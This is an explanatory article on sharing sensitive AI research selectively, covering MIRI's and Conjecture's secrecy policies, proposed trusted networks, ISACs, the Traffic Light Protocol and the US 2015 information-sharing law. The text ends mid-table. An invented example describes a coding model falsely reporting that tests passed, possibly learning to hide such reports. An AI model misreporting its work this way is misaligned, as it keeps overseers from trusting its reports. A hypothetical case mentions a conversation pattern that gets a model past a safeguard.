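# Sharing Sensitive AI Research with Trusted Parties Only

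## What selective sharing is

In AI research, selective sharing means giving a finding to chosen recipients on stated terms, instead of publishing it or keeping it from everyone. The finding might be a new way to train a model, a weakness in a safeguard, or a test result that shows a system doing something dangerous. A trusted party is any person or organization that the holder of the finding has chosen to receive it, whether or not they deserve that trust.

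A finding is dual-use when the same knowledge can serve helpful and harmful ends. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He included ordinary competition, since a rival who learns more grows stronger even if he means no harm. In AI, criminals might use a published method, and companies that learn each other's methods might race harder and skimp on safety.

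Machine-learning researchers have traditionally made their papers, and often their code and data, public. OpenAI departed from this practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible English, but withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) recount in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. By 2023, OpenAI was withholding information for commercial reasons as well. It left the model's size, hardware and training data out of its GPT-4 report, citing both competition and safety. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues include this case in their review, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*.

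Complete openness was never quite the rule in AI research. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) write in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* that few researchers always publish a working system, and many omit details that others would need to repeat the work. Researchers hold these things back mostly for practical and commercial reasons.

### Four choices

Anyone who shares a finding selectively must decide who receives it, how much of it they receive, when they receive it, and on what terms. Whittlestone and Ovadya list the first three, which they call distribution, content and timing. The terms are a separate decision because two people can have the same document on the same day but very different rights over it.

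In a longer companion paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) describe several ways to pick recipients. A holder could judge each applicant separately, or an auditor could clear a person once for all material at a given level of risk. Research groups could also build their own circles informally and keep a shared repository.

Researchers can share a result to different degrees. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes a scale that runs from a rough idea, through an outline of the algorithm, to a trained model with its source code and a tutorial. The less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which slows honest and dishonest users alike. Who benefits also depends on what is shared. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the scientific insight most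 helps very capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people who could not have written it from the paper, and the trained model helps those who cannot afford the training.

Redaction means removing passages from a document before releasing it more widely. It works best when the danger lies in the details, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen. Bostrom distinguishes these data hazards from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a competent reader to work out the rest. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. If a paper describes a technique that fits in one sentence, its title may reveal the technique even after the text is redacted.

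An embargo is an agreement that recipients keep a finding private until a set date or event, such as another team's discovery of the same thing. Wasil and colleagues propose that a laboratory write up a risky result, give it a verifiable timestamp, store it in an encrypted repository and publish it once somebody else has published something similar. They borrow the idea from Robert Hooke, who announced his law of springs as an anagram, which secured him the credit without revealing the law. A modern laboratory would find it harder to secure credit this way, since two papers that appear close together tend to split the citations.

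The terms of sharing set out whether recipients may keep the material, pass it on or publish from it. A nondisclosure agreement is a contract in which a recipient promises not to reveal what they learn. Terms can also require secure storage, or let the holder inspect how a recipient handles the material. None of them can undo a disclosure. Wasil and colleagues stress that a holder can publish withheld material later but cannot take back what has been published. This favours sharing with few recipients at first when the danger is unclear, though delaying a warning by a year may make it worthless.

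### The range of options

Between publishing everything and saying nothing lie at least six arrangements.

| Option | What the holder of the finding does |
|---|---|
| Full publication | Posts everything, for anyone to keep and reuse |
| Redacted version | Publishes the document without the passages most useful for harm |
| Embargo | Tells some people now, on a promise of silence until a date or event |
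| Access on request | Publishes an outline and gives code, data or methods to applicants who pass a check |
| Closed group | Circulates the finding among members who accept rules on passing it on |
| Confidential exchange between companies | Gives the finding to rival developers under an agreement |
| Notice to a government | Reports the finding privately to officials who may be able to act |
| Full withholding | Tells nobody outside the organisation |

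The rows run roughly from open to closed, but this order does not rank them by consequence. A notice to one ministry may reach fewer people than a disclosure to a closed group of researchers and still have larger consequences, because a government, unlike a research group, can issue orders.

Holders also combine the options. In 2012, scientists discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin. They left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but gave it to colleagues who could work on an antitoxin. Wasil and colleagues cite the case as a voluntary precaution by individual scientists. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, to study the threat. The team published Grover's code and data immediately, but for some months it gave the larger trained model only to researchers who wrote to request it.

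*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)* proposes sharing alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, much as drug companies share their work. Drug companies keep their manufacturing routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. In alignment research, evaluation procedures and overall results would be public, as would code and data where the law allows. Vetted outsiders who repeat or attack the work would see the sensitive material under controls.

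### An invented example

In a hypothetical but plausible case, a safety team at an AI company finds that its programming model sometimes reports that software has passed its tests when it has not. The team changes how training rewards the model for checking its own work, and the false reports almost disappear. But a model that catches its own mistakes also solves harder problems, so the company could now build a stronger system for the same money. Because the same change produces both the fix and the capability gain, no one can share the fix without also sharing the gain.

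An allied researcher at a university could check whether the repair is real or the model has only learned to hide its false reports better, which the team that invented the method may have trouble noticing. She could repeat the work on small models and look for cases where it breaks. She can't afford to train a leading model, so the capability gain is of little use to her. The main risk is that she tells someone who could make much more use of it.

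A rival company could do both the most good and the most damage with the finding. It could remove the same failure from a widely used product, perhaps within weeks, but it would also get the stronger model. How much it gains depends on whether it could have discovered the finding itself. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of actors who are capable enough to apply a finding but could not have discovered it themselves. A well-funded company with weaker researchers gains far more than a leading rival that was a few weeks from finding the trick. If that company is also careless about safety, the finding may do net harm. Shevlane and Dafoe's paper deals mainly with deliberate misuse, but they suggest in an appendix that the same reasoning could extend to negligent users.

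Sharing such results with rivals could slow a race between them, according to an economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI (2026)*. If all of a country's laboratories work from one shared stock of findings, research gives none of them a private lead, and each has to count all the danger its work adds. In a worked case with three laboratories, and under a technical condition on the solution, the share going to research falls to 0.06%, the level they would choose if they coordinated. Merely ending the contest between them leaves it at 0.33%. The result weakens if laboratories keep some research outside the pool, which restores the private reason to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read whatever the laboratories published. Both gaps matter for the safety team in the example, whose competitors are unlikely to agree to pool everything.

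A government institute that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could look for the false reports in other companies' systems and warn departments that rely on them. It would also know that a jump in capability was coming. Because the institute sells no competing model, sharing the finding with it would add less to the race than sharing it with a rival firm. But it cannot repair anyone's product by itself, and officials might want the stronger model for purposes the safety team did not intend.

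Publishing the research would reach all of these recipients and everyone else. Programmers would learn to distrust a model's report that the tests have passed, and critics no company would have thought to invite could look for flaws in the method. Every developer, including the careless ones, would get the repair and also the capability gain, which nobody could withdraw afterwards.

The team could publish the failure and its evidence at once, since the public benefits mostly from the warning. Most of the danger comes from the method, so the team could give that only to a few researchers who would test it, and tell the institute about both. Whether to tell rivals would depend on how careful they are and how soon they would find the method anyway. The second consideration needs care, because any researcher with a risky paper can argue that someone else will publish it soon. Shevlane and Dafoe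 would exclude that argument from the decision and have researchers ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. Their advice concerns publication by other researchers, and their framework still counts the chance that a rival will discover the method independently.

The split also fails if the recipe is simple enough to guess. A competent rival who reads that a training change stopped false test reports may need only a few tries to find that change.

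### Findings and access to models

Sharing a finding is different from letting someone use a model. A customer who queries a model over the internet sees its answers but learns little about how the company made it. Brundage and colleagues call this central access and treat it separately from sharing research. Later writers use the term structured access, meaning controlled use without the means to copy the system. Such access is relevant here only when it provides findings, for instance when an outside tester also reads internal documents or when the tests reveal something new. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) presents as an example of cooperation on safety. Anyone could already use those models, so the new knowledge was in the test results.

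### The 2018 proposal

Brundage and colleagues gave an early description of selective sharing for AI in a 2018 report, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before. In discussing sharing regimes that favour safety and security, they asked whether researchers could share some results only with a predetermined set of people and organisations that met certain criteria. Members might need good information security and sound ethical norms, and might have to accept random inspections by other members or by an outside agency the group had agreed on. Their example was research that uses AI to attack computer systems, which trusted organisations could use to find their own weaknesses but which would do harm if it spread.

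The model came from cybersecurity, where firms in the same sector exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Brundage and colleagues hoped that selective sharing would keep part of the benefit of open research, by letting many people examine a problem together, with less risk of spreading the means of attack. If the trusted group concluded that wider release would do no harm, it would publish the research.

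They proposed all this as a subject for study and left the hard questions open: how a group would judge whether an applicant was trustworthy, whether all AI results or only some should first be shared with a limited group, and whether the rules would cover informal notes as well as code and papers. They also warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy, and asked anyone who restricts publication to explain why in public. Whittlestone and Ovadya later raised a related worry, that less openness could leave control over AI with a few rich research groups and nations.

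The 2018 proposal is also limited because it covers only people who mean to do harm and sets aside races between developers. Secure storage and inspection are sensible tests against thieves and criminals, but the rival company in the invented example could pass them all and still use the finding to speed up its own development.

Researchers and policy writers have since answered the 2018 questions in at least five ways. Some would keep results inside small trusted groups and release them only by deliberate decision. Others want AI companies to warn one another quickly, as cybersecurity teams do, with labels that limit further sharing. A third group wants governments to learn of dangerous findings confidentially, before the public does, because governments have powers that companies lack. A fourth would let vetted outsiders examine a company's internal evidence and publish a redacted report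 on it. Defenders of openness oppose all four proposals, arguing that closed channels shut out the critics who would have caught mistakes.

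## The case for keeping results within small trusted groups

Some AI safety researchers would keep risky results within small trusted groups because the person who makes a discovery usually cannot tell what others will build on it in five or ten years, when it is too late to withdraw it. These researchers also tend to think that AI smarter than people could end human life, and that AI researchers know far more about making AI powerful than about making it safe. If they are right, even a small advance towards more powerful systems does serious harm, and avoiding that harm may justify a slower exchange of ideas.

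### MIRI's rule of 2018

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, made its research "nondisclosed by default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the dangers of open publication.

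MIRI wanted to replace vague notions, such as "aiming" an AI at a goal, with concepts precise enough to reason with. Mathematicians had done this for infinity, which confused even the best minds of 1700 but which students can now learn about. Starting in 2017, MIRI also looked for a new basis for AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, the standard method of training a model by making many small changes to its internal numbers to reduce its errors.

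MIRI (2018) gave its reasons for secrecy in a post by Nate Soares, its executive director. Soares illustrated the main one with two older ideas. Interval arithmetic makes a computer's calculations more trustworthy but no faster, by replacing each number with an upper and a lower bound that show how large the rounding error can be. The people who developed machine learning relied on probability theory, even though it does not classify photographs by itself. Soares argued that MIRI should share its findings as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but that publishing them could help others build dangerous systems years later if they were more like probability theory. He thought it very hard to tell in advance which they would resemble, and concluded that MIRI should delay release, possibly for a very long time.

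Soares admitted that this reason weakens if powerful AI is near. If existing methods were already close to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), MIRI's theories would have little time to make AI more capable. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how near powerful AI was, and Soares did not want a policy that was safe only if it was near.

Soares also expected secrecy to speed up the research. He and his colleagues had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, which might include most of the ideas worth having. MIRI therefore tried closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, except perhaps after a tedious approval process and with everyone's active support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely and had wider-ranging discussions. The 2018 rule extended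 this approach to the whole organisation. Researchers could share an idea with colleagues at once, and MIRI would examine its dangers only before telling outsiders.

These reports come from people who had chosen to work at MIRI. Some of what researchers felt at the closed retreats may also have come from the quiet and the company rather than the privacy. MIRI (2020) described surprisingly large benefits from quiet and company when many of its researchers lived and worked together in rural areas during the pandemic.

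Soares had two lesser reasons. Writing for outsiders takes time and worrying about their reaction is distracting, which is why some start-up founders prefer to work in secret at first. Outsiders would also gain little from half-formed ideas. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell expressed his ideas in a few equations, and Soares thought most practical scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations.

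Under the rule, MIRI could still decide later whether to share each finding with the general public, other closed safety groups, or groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. Soares did not explain how MIRI would choose the groups.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, to get criticism from researchers elsewhere, and to persuade donors who could not see its work. He acknowledged that the policy would damage collaboration with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, though he offered them little beyond an invitation to get in touch or join the staff. Delaying publication would also leave others less time to build on a finding, and someone might waste effort rediscovering it. He still predicted that, on balance, the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research.

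MIRI did not require all its researchers to keep their work private by default. In 2019, Evan Hubinger announced in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he was joining and that his research would stay public by default. MIRI had agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception. Hubinger thought making advanced AI safe would take the work of an entire field, but he promised to check each result for possible harm before releasing it. A commenter on the announcement argued that a research programme needs no approval process if everyone in it thinks the work should obviously be public, but warned that machine-learning researchers, whose field rewards publication, will often call their work obviously safe without enough evidence.

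### What became of MIRI's research

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the undisclosed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to give it most of their effort, partly because progress had been too slow for the time they thought remained. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others moved to different experiments.

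It is unclear whether secrecy contributed to this failure. Soares had predicted that the rule would speed up research, and he later gave slow progress as a reason for stopping. But he named three possible causes of the failure (his team's mistakes, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the theory) and wrote that he did not know which was to blame. Outsiders can hardly do better while the work stays unpublished and they have no openly run version of the project to compare it with. MIRI published other research in those years, including Hubinger's survey of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, but it warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole.

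No one can tell from this record whether secrecy prevented harm, either. If the ideas did not work, publishing them might not have helped anyone build anything. But they might have contained something a large company could use, in which case MIRI's silence did some good that outsiders can't see. If MIRI had published the theory, critics might have found a flaw in it in 2018 and saved MIRI two years, or they might have misunderstood it, as Soares thought readers of MIRI's published papers often did.

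In 2024 MIRI's new chief executive announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research of any kind. MIRI would press governments for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its two reasons had little to do with secrecy: it had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and officials and the public had been more receptive than it expected.

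The undisclosed work came up again during MIRI's 2025 fundraising. On a forum for effective altruists, who try to give money where it does the most good, one member asked MIRI for a list of its outputs and spending over several years. The member suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still state how many hours they took, what class of project they were and whether they were still running. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that fear of speeding up AI explained the old research rule but not the missing lists. The employee said MIRI wanted to be free to try odd projects without justifying each one exhaustively, and accepted that some donors would rightly give less as a result. The employee also said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. Donors have to take on trust the employee's view that it was still the right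 bet.

### Conjecture's procedure

In July 2022 Conjecture, an AI alignment start-up, adopted rules under which its own staff should not learn how many secret projects existed unless they needed to know, so it would probably have thought even that list too revealing. MIRI's post had explained why a group might keep its results private, but Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) is more useful to anyone who wants to run such a group because it sets out the steps.

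Conjecture's rules cover only information that could make AI more capable, not information that would merely embarrass the company. Code that trains models faster is an obvious case. But Conjecture also wanted to hide that it used, or was even interested in, a published technique for faster training, because disclosing this would draw attention to the technique. An employee who is asked directly should admit that Conjecture has a policy of hiding such things and explain why.

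Every project at Conjecture is secret, private or public. Members may share secret information only with specific, named individuals, and private information only with a loosely defined group, such as all of Conjecture or some circle of alignment researchers. They may share public information with anyone. Conjecture told its staff to use the private level sparingly and to choose secret or public, which are clearer, where they could.

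When a project begins, its leader meets the coordinator, who has access to every secret and private project and who at Conjecture was the chief executive, Connor Leahy. They establish what the project covers, where the information already exists, who knows about it, who ought to know, and which level of secrecy fits. Technical work that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Anyone may ask for secrecy, and the coordinator must justify a refusal. Each secret or private project gets an access document, which lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more widely. Conjecture acknowledged that the list is itself a small security risk, and let only project members see it.

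To add someone to a secret project, a member first talks to the project leader and then informs all the other members, who may object. The coordinator decides if anyone objects, and can veto the newcomer even if nobody does, but is supposed to use this veto only when they have private information about why the newcomer is a bad choice. The newcomer may work elsewhere. When two organisations collaborate on a secret project, both coordinators have access to it.

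Changing a project's level has its own rules.

| Change | What Conjecture requires |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every member of the project and the coordinator agree |
| Private to public | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public to private | Staff should avoid this, since anything dangerous enough to withdraw should probably become secret |
| Public or private to secret | The person who proposes it makes the case, and the coordinator (usually with the project leader) agrees |

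Members should share secret and private information by speech where possible, rather than in messages or documents. This leaves fewer records for a thief to take, though it also makes it harder for colleagues to check the information later. Conjecture asks staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and immediately fires anyone who leaks deliberately, including senior managers. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate and must be open about that decision with everyone who shares the secret. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next manager in line judges the case, perhaps with outside reviewers. Conjecture treats honest mistakes more leniently because it wants people to report them quickly.

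In its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, Conjecture justified limiting what its own staff could share with one another by arguing that a secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. It also expected secrecy to strain its employees, since they mostly socialised with one another and talked about work. Someone who feels stressed or isolated is more likely to leak, so Conjecture considered giving secret teams a confidant who would know the outline of a project but not the details.

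Several readers found faults in the procedure. One pointed out that unanimous consent becomes harder to get as a group grows. For example, if each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a release, five members will all agree about 59% of the time, and twenty only about 12%. A large group would therefore have more trouble both keeping its secrets and releasing them on purpose. The reader wanted a rule whose requirements grew more slowly than the group.

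Another reader worried about the coordinator, who has great power over projects without necessarily working on them. A team might wait for permission to consult a colleague, then discover that an earlier conversation would have saved it two months. This reader wanted coordinators to answer waiting teams extremely fast. Conjecture's guidance to its staff, by contrast, requires an employee who meets a useful person at a short event to complete the whole process before discussing a secret, and Conjecture described the delay as intended. This fits its fear of leaks, but a slow coordinator also delays safe conversations.

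A third reader noticed that Conjecture had explained at length how to handle a hazardous idea but had given only five examples to help people recognise one. Under its rules, the project leader and the coordinator have to judge whether an idea is hazardous.

It is unclear whether Conjecture still works this way. It promised to review the policy every quarter, but the published text is dated July 2022 and mentions no later review. One early reader asked for a report after six months, and said that secrecy might make it hard to write.

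### A network across organisations

Conjecture's rules apply to one company and its partners. In 2023 Soares proposed a wider group for sharing interpretability research, which studies what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he praised this research but encouraged researchers to stop publishing findings that could significantly advance capabilities. He proposed that they share such findings freely within a network across organisations, whose members had committed not to use them to build more powerful systems.

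The membership tests that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2018 included no such commitment. Soares did not say how the network would define the commitment or check that members kept it.

He did not think interpretability had become dangerous yet. He wanted the field to grow, and closing it too early would hinder that. But he expected researchers to stumble on ways to make AI more powerful before they learned enough to make it safe, and he thought they would need to go private before that happened. He also thought secrecy was much more urgent for work aimed directly at capabilities. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, an essay from April 2023, similarly recommends that researchers first send work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish low-risk work widely.

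One commenter argued that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. In this view, a reliable way to steer a powerful AI is itself a capability, and experiments on how an AI keeps its goals while it improves itself would also teach people to build self-improving AI. Another commenter agreed and described the trusted network in more detail. It would have nondisclosure agreements, either legally binding or honour-based, a central list of trusted people and organisations, and perhaps a forum off the public internet. Its members would have to accept slower research.

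How much slower interpretability research would be depends on how it makes progress. A few people working in private can have one big insight, but software improves because thousands of users complain about it, correct it and add to it. One commenter expected interpretability to advance mainly through software tools, and would accept capabilities six months further ahead in return for tools that let everyone look inside their own models. If the commenter is wrong about how interpretability advances, Soares's network would slow it much less.

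Another commenter worried that if cautious researchers go private or slow down, those who see little danger will keep sharing their work and may end up building the most advanced systems.

The commenters also doubted that interpretability had helped capabilities much. One knew of only two papers, both from the same laboratory, in which it had improved language models. This commenter had thought most progress came from trying changes to a model's design and keeping those that worked. But this trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so developers might start looking to interpretability for ideas. Soares's prediction was about what would happen if interpretability became more successful, so the scarcity of examples up to 2023 does not refute it.

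### Leake's case for near-total privacy

Soares would close a field when it approaches dangerous results. In 2024, Tamsin Leake, co-founder and head of research at the AI agent theory group Orthogonal, went much further and argued that almost all ideas about AI should already be shared only privately among trusted alignment researchers.

The argument starts with an imbalance between two groups. Many well-funded people are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while far fewer are trying to build a safe version, which is harder. Leake thinks nearly every published idea helps the first group more, because a few changes can make a safe design unsafe and because the larger group has more resources to exploit the idea. What matters is that alignment researchers succeed first, so a researcher should ask whether a finding helps safety more than it helps capabilities,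 not just whether it helps safety.

Leake applied this even to published ideas, since drawing attention to them can still do harm, and to minor findings, since small harms add up. In another post, Leake suggested, with some uncertainty, that even telling people how powerful AI is may do more harm than good, because a single strong group that decides to build it could kill everyone. Leake admitted that no infrastructure existed for sharing ideas privately and advised researchers to keep their ideas to themselves, so under this argument anyone outside an existing trusted group would tell nobody.

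One critic answered with a rough estimate, which assumed that ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety and that they are equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, that work would speed up by only about 10%, and the accidental help from published safety research should be smaller still. If ending publication slowed safety research by half, a figure the critic chose only for illustration, safety would lose far more than it gained. Another commenter replied that a single discovery can have a much larger effect than such averages suggest. In the commenter's example, OpenAI turned a text predictor into a widely useful product through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers. The critic doubted that example, and nobody in the exchange had measured either effect.

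Others thought Leake overrated ideas, because AI researchers have more ideas than they can try and ignore most of those without strong experiments or a respected name behind them. If they are right, the sensitive information is the evidence that a technique works. Conjecture wanted to hide something similar when it told staff not to reveal which published techniques it used.

Another critic wrote that the best people cannot do their best thinking under paranoid secrecy. The reports from MIRI's retreats seem to contradict this, but MIRI's researchers could talk freely to everyone in the room. A researcher who follows Leake's advice without belonging to a group cannot talk to anyone and, as one commenter noted, would also struggle to build a reputation.

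Some commenters tried to design the missing infrastructure. One proposed a forum where members would have to declare that they were about to read a restricted post, so that its author could see who had read it. The forum would freeze the access of anyone who read unusually many. Another commenter pointed out that readers could take screenshots. A more general doubt was that any private community large enough to matter will attract spies, and that dividing it finely enough to keep them out will stifle the lively exchange that research needs.

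In the discussion, Leake described the essay's purpose more mildly, as getting the many researchers who publish by habit to weigh the effects first. Leake also thought that research on which goals to give an AI, as opposed to how to instil them, tends to be good to publish. One critic, who rejected Leake's conclusion in one of the longest replies, still recommended that researchers form high-trust working groups, share their results internally, and consider the possible harm before releasing them more widely, perhaps in stages. The critic added that many people in alignment organisations already worked this way.

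## The case for sharing warnings as cybersecurity groups do

Small trusted groups exist to stop findings from spreading, but some people worry more that warnings won't spread, and that one AI company will suffer a failure another already knew about. They want AI developers to copy the computer security industry, where competing firms warn one another in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggested this model in 2018. In 2019, Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that computer security already had procedures and institutions for handling dangerous information, and urged AI researchers to explore what their own might look like. Large AI developers now exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, and the US government has proposed an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI.

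The main argument is that rivals often face the same attackers. A criminal who breaks into one bank can try the same method on another. A warning therefore helps the second bank a lot, and the first loses little by giving it, because banks don't compete for customers on their lists of suspicious internet addresses. AI companies also face common attackers, who try to steal their models or get past their safeguards.

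Defenders also need warnings sooner now that attackers use AI. In a November 2026 letter, 35 US business groups argued that advanced AI can find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have very little time to react (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The groups were lobbying for legal protections that benefit their own members.

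### How an ISAC works

ISACs began in the United States, where President Clinton issued a directive in 1998 encouraging industries that run essential services, such as banking and electricity, to set up centres for exchanging security warnings. Financial firms opened one the following year. Companies apply to join an ISAC, normally pay a fee, and accept rules on confidentiality.

A member that notices an attack reports it to the centre. Staff there remove the member's name, because a company that reports an attack may be admitting that its defences failed. They then compare the report with others, work out what the attacker is doing, and warn all members.

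The US government runs a similar service nationally, called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), created it in 2016. An indicator is a technical sign of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) describes how the service works. An organisation signs terms of use and connects its computers to the service. When it submits an indicator, software checks for personal information and sends anything doubtful to a human reviewer. CISA then removes the sender's identity and passes the indicator to the other participants' machines in real time, with a score that helps them decide whether to act on it. ISACs can also take part and forward what they receive to their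 members.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

Someone who sends a warning also needs a quick way to tell recipients how widely they may share it. A British government centre introduced the Traffic Light Protocol for this purpose in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer attacks, published the current standard, version 2.0, in August 2022. It has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant.

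| Label | Whom the recipient may tell |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody. The information is only for the individuals who received it |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Anyone in the recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

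The source chooses the label and must make sure recipients understand it. According to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*, a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than the label allows must first get the source's explicit permission. The source can also add its own restrictions. However, the labels are only instructions, and the protocol does nothing to stop a recipient from ignoring them.

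A hypothetical case shows how the labels and the centre work together. An AI company discovers that a certain pattern of conversation makes its model ignore a safeguard. It does not know whether other models have the same weakness. Its security team writes a report on how to recognise the pattern in usage records, how often it worked and which fixes failed. The team leaves out customers' names and details of the safeguard's training, marks the report TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and sends it to an ISAC for AI developers.

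The ISAC's analysts remove the company's name and try the pattern on other publicly available models, and it works on two of them. They also remember that another member described something similar a month earlier, so they get permission to combine the two reports and send the result to every member under the same label.

A second developer finds the weakness in its own model and adds a filter. It wants to warn a hospital that uses the model, but sharing with clients is not allowed under TLP:AMBER+STRICT. It asks the ISAC for permission, the ISAC passes the request to the unnamed source, and the source changes the label to TLP:AMBER. Once most developers have protected their models, the source writes a TLP:GREEN summary for security researchers. Some months later it releases a TLP:CLEAR notice that describes the weakness to the public without giving the pattern.

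Anonymity would give AI companies little protection. A bank can hide among the many members of a large ISAC, but if only half a dozen companies build leading AI models, their engineers could often guess which of them had sent a report. A company that expects rivals to identify it may delay reporting a problem until it has a fix, or may not report it at all.

### Telling the maker first

An ISAC warns possible victims, but when the danger is a flaw in a particular product, security researchers usually tell the maker first, because only the maker can fix it properly. This practice is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the maker confirms it and prepares a fix, and the researcher publishes after a set period. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at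 Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days, and can notify many makers at once when their products share a flaw.

The waiting period keeps criminals from learning about the flaw before the maker can fix it. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem while the finder keeps quiet. The embargo that Wasil and colleagues propose has no deadline, so it might last for years and puts no pressure on anyone to fix the problem.

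When the finder publishes, users also learn why they should install the update, and other researchers can look for the same mistake elsewhere. Most of these benefits depend on a fix being available by then.

### The 2015 Act

Companies that want to warn their rivals have legal reasons to hesitate. Competition law makes them nervous about exchanging confidential information, customers might sue over what they share, and a journalist or competitor might use a public-records request to get a report from the government. The US Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to remove these obstacles. Under the Act, as Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) sets out, companies that follow its rules have three main protections:

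- Nobody can hold them liable for sharing the information, or for certain related activities such as monitoring their computer systems.
- They do not break antitrust law by exchanging it with competitors.
- Federal and state disclosure laws do not apply to it, so people cannot get it through a public-records request.

The Act covers signs of threats to computer systems and measures to defend against them. Sharing this information is voluntary, but companies that share it must remove personal information.

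An AI company would probably have these protections if it warned rivals that thieves had tried to copy its model's files. The Act's definition of a threat indicator also includes methods of defeating a security control, which might cover the conversation pattern in the invented case. It is much less clear that the Act would protect a report that a model deceives its users, because no attacker is involved. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI.

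Michael Daniel heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but wants Congress to add some, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the answers of a competitor's model. A House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act and address AI used for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The bill would still fall short of protecting companies that exchange findings about how their own models behave.

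Companies also cannot be sure that the Act will last. It expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it on 12 November. It lapsed again on 30 January 2026. On 3 February President Trump signed a renewal that ran until 30 September and applied retroactively to the first lapse, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains. Congress then extended it through a temporary funding bill. As of 23 November 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

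Members of both parties support a longer renewal. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long extension only if Congress also bars officials from pressuring social media companies over what their users post.

The lapses give a rough idea of how much the protections matter. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) says that companies kept sharing during the first lapse, although they had to reconsider their legal risks. Daniel had not seen much change either, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share, and most AI developers would be new to sharing. The first lapse lasted only six weeks, so it is weak evidence of what companies would do if the protections ended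 permanently.

In 2026 the US Treasury set up an AI project called Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies and government agencies work together to find and fix software flaws quickly. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that trade associations told House leaders the project would be at risk without the Act's protections.

### How well the sharing has worked

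The department's inspector general has audited AIS every two years, so it is one of the few sharing systems with a long public record. Participation grew quickly at first and then collapsed.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
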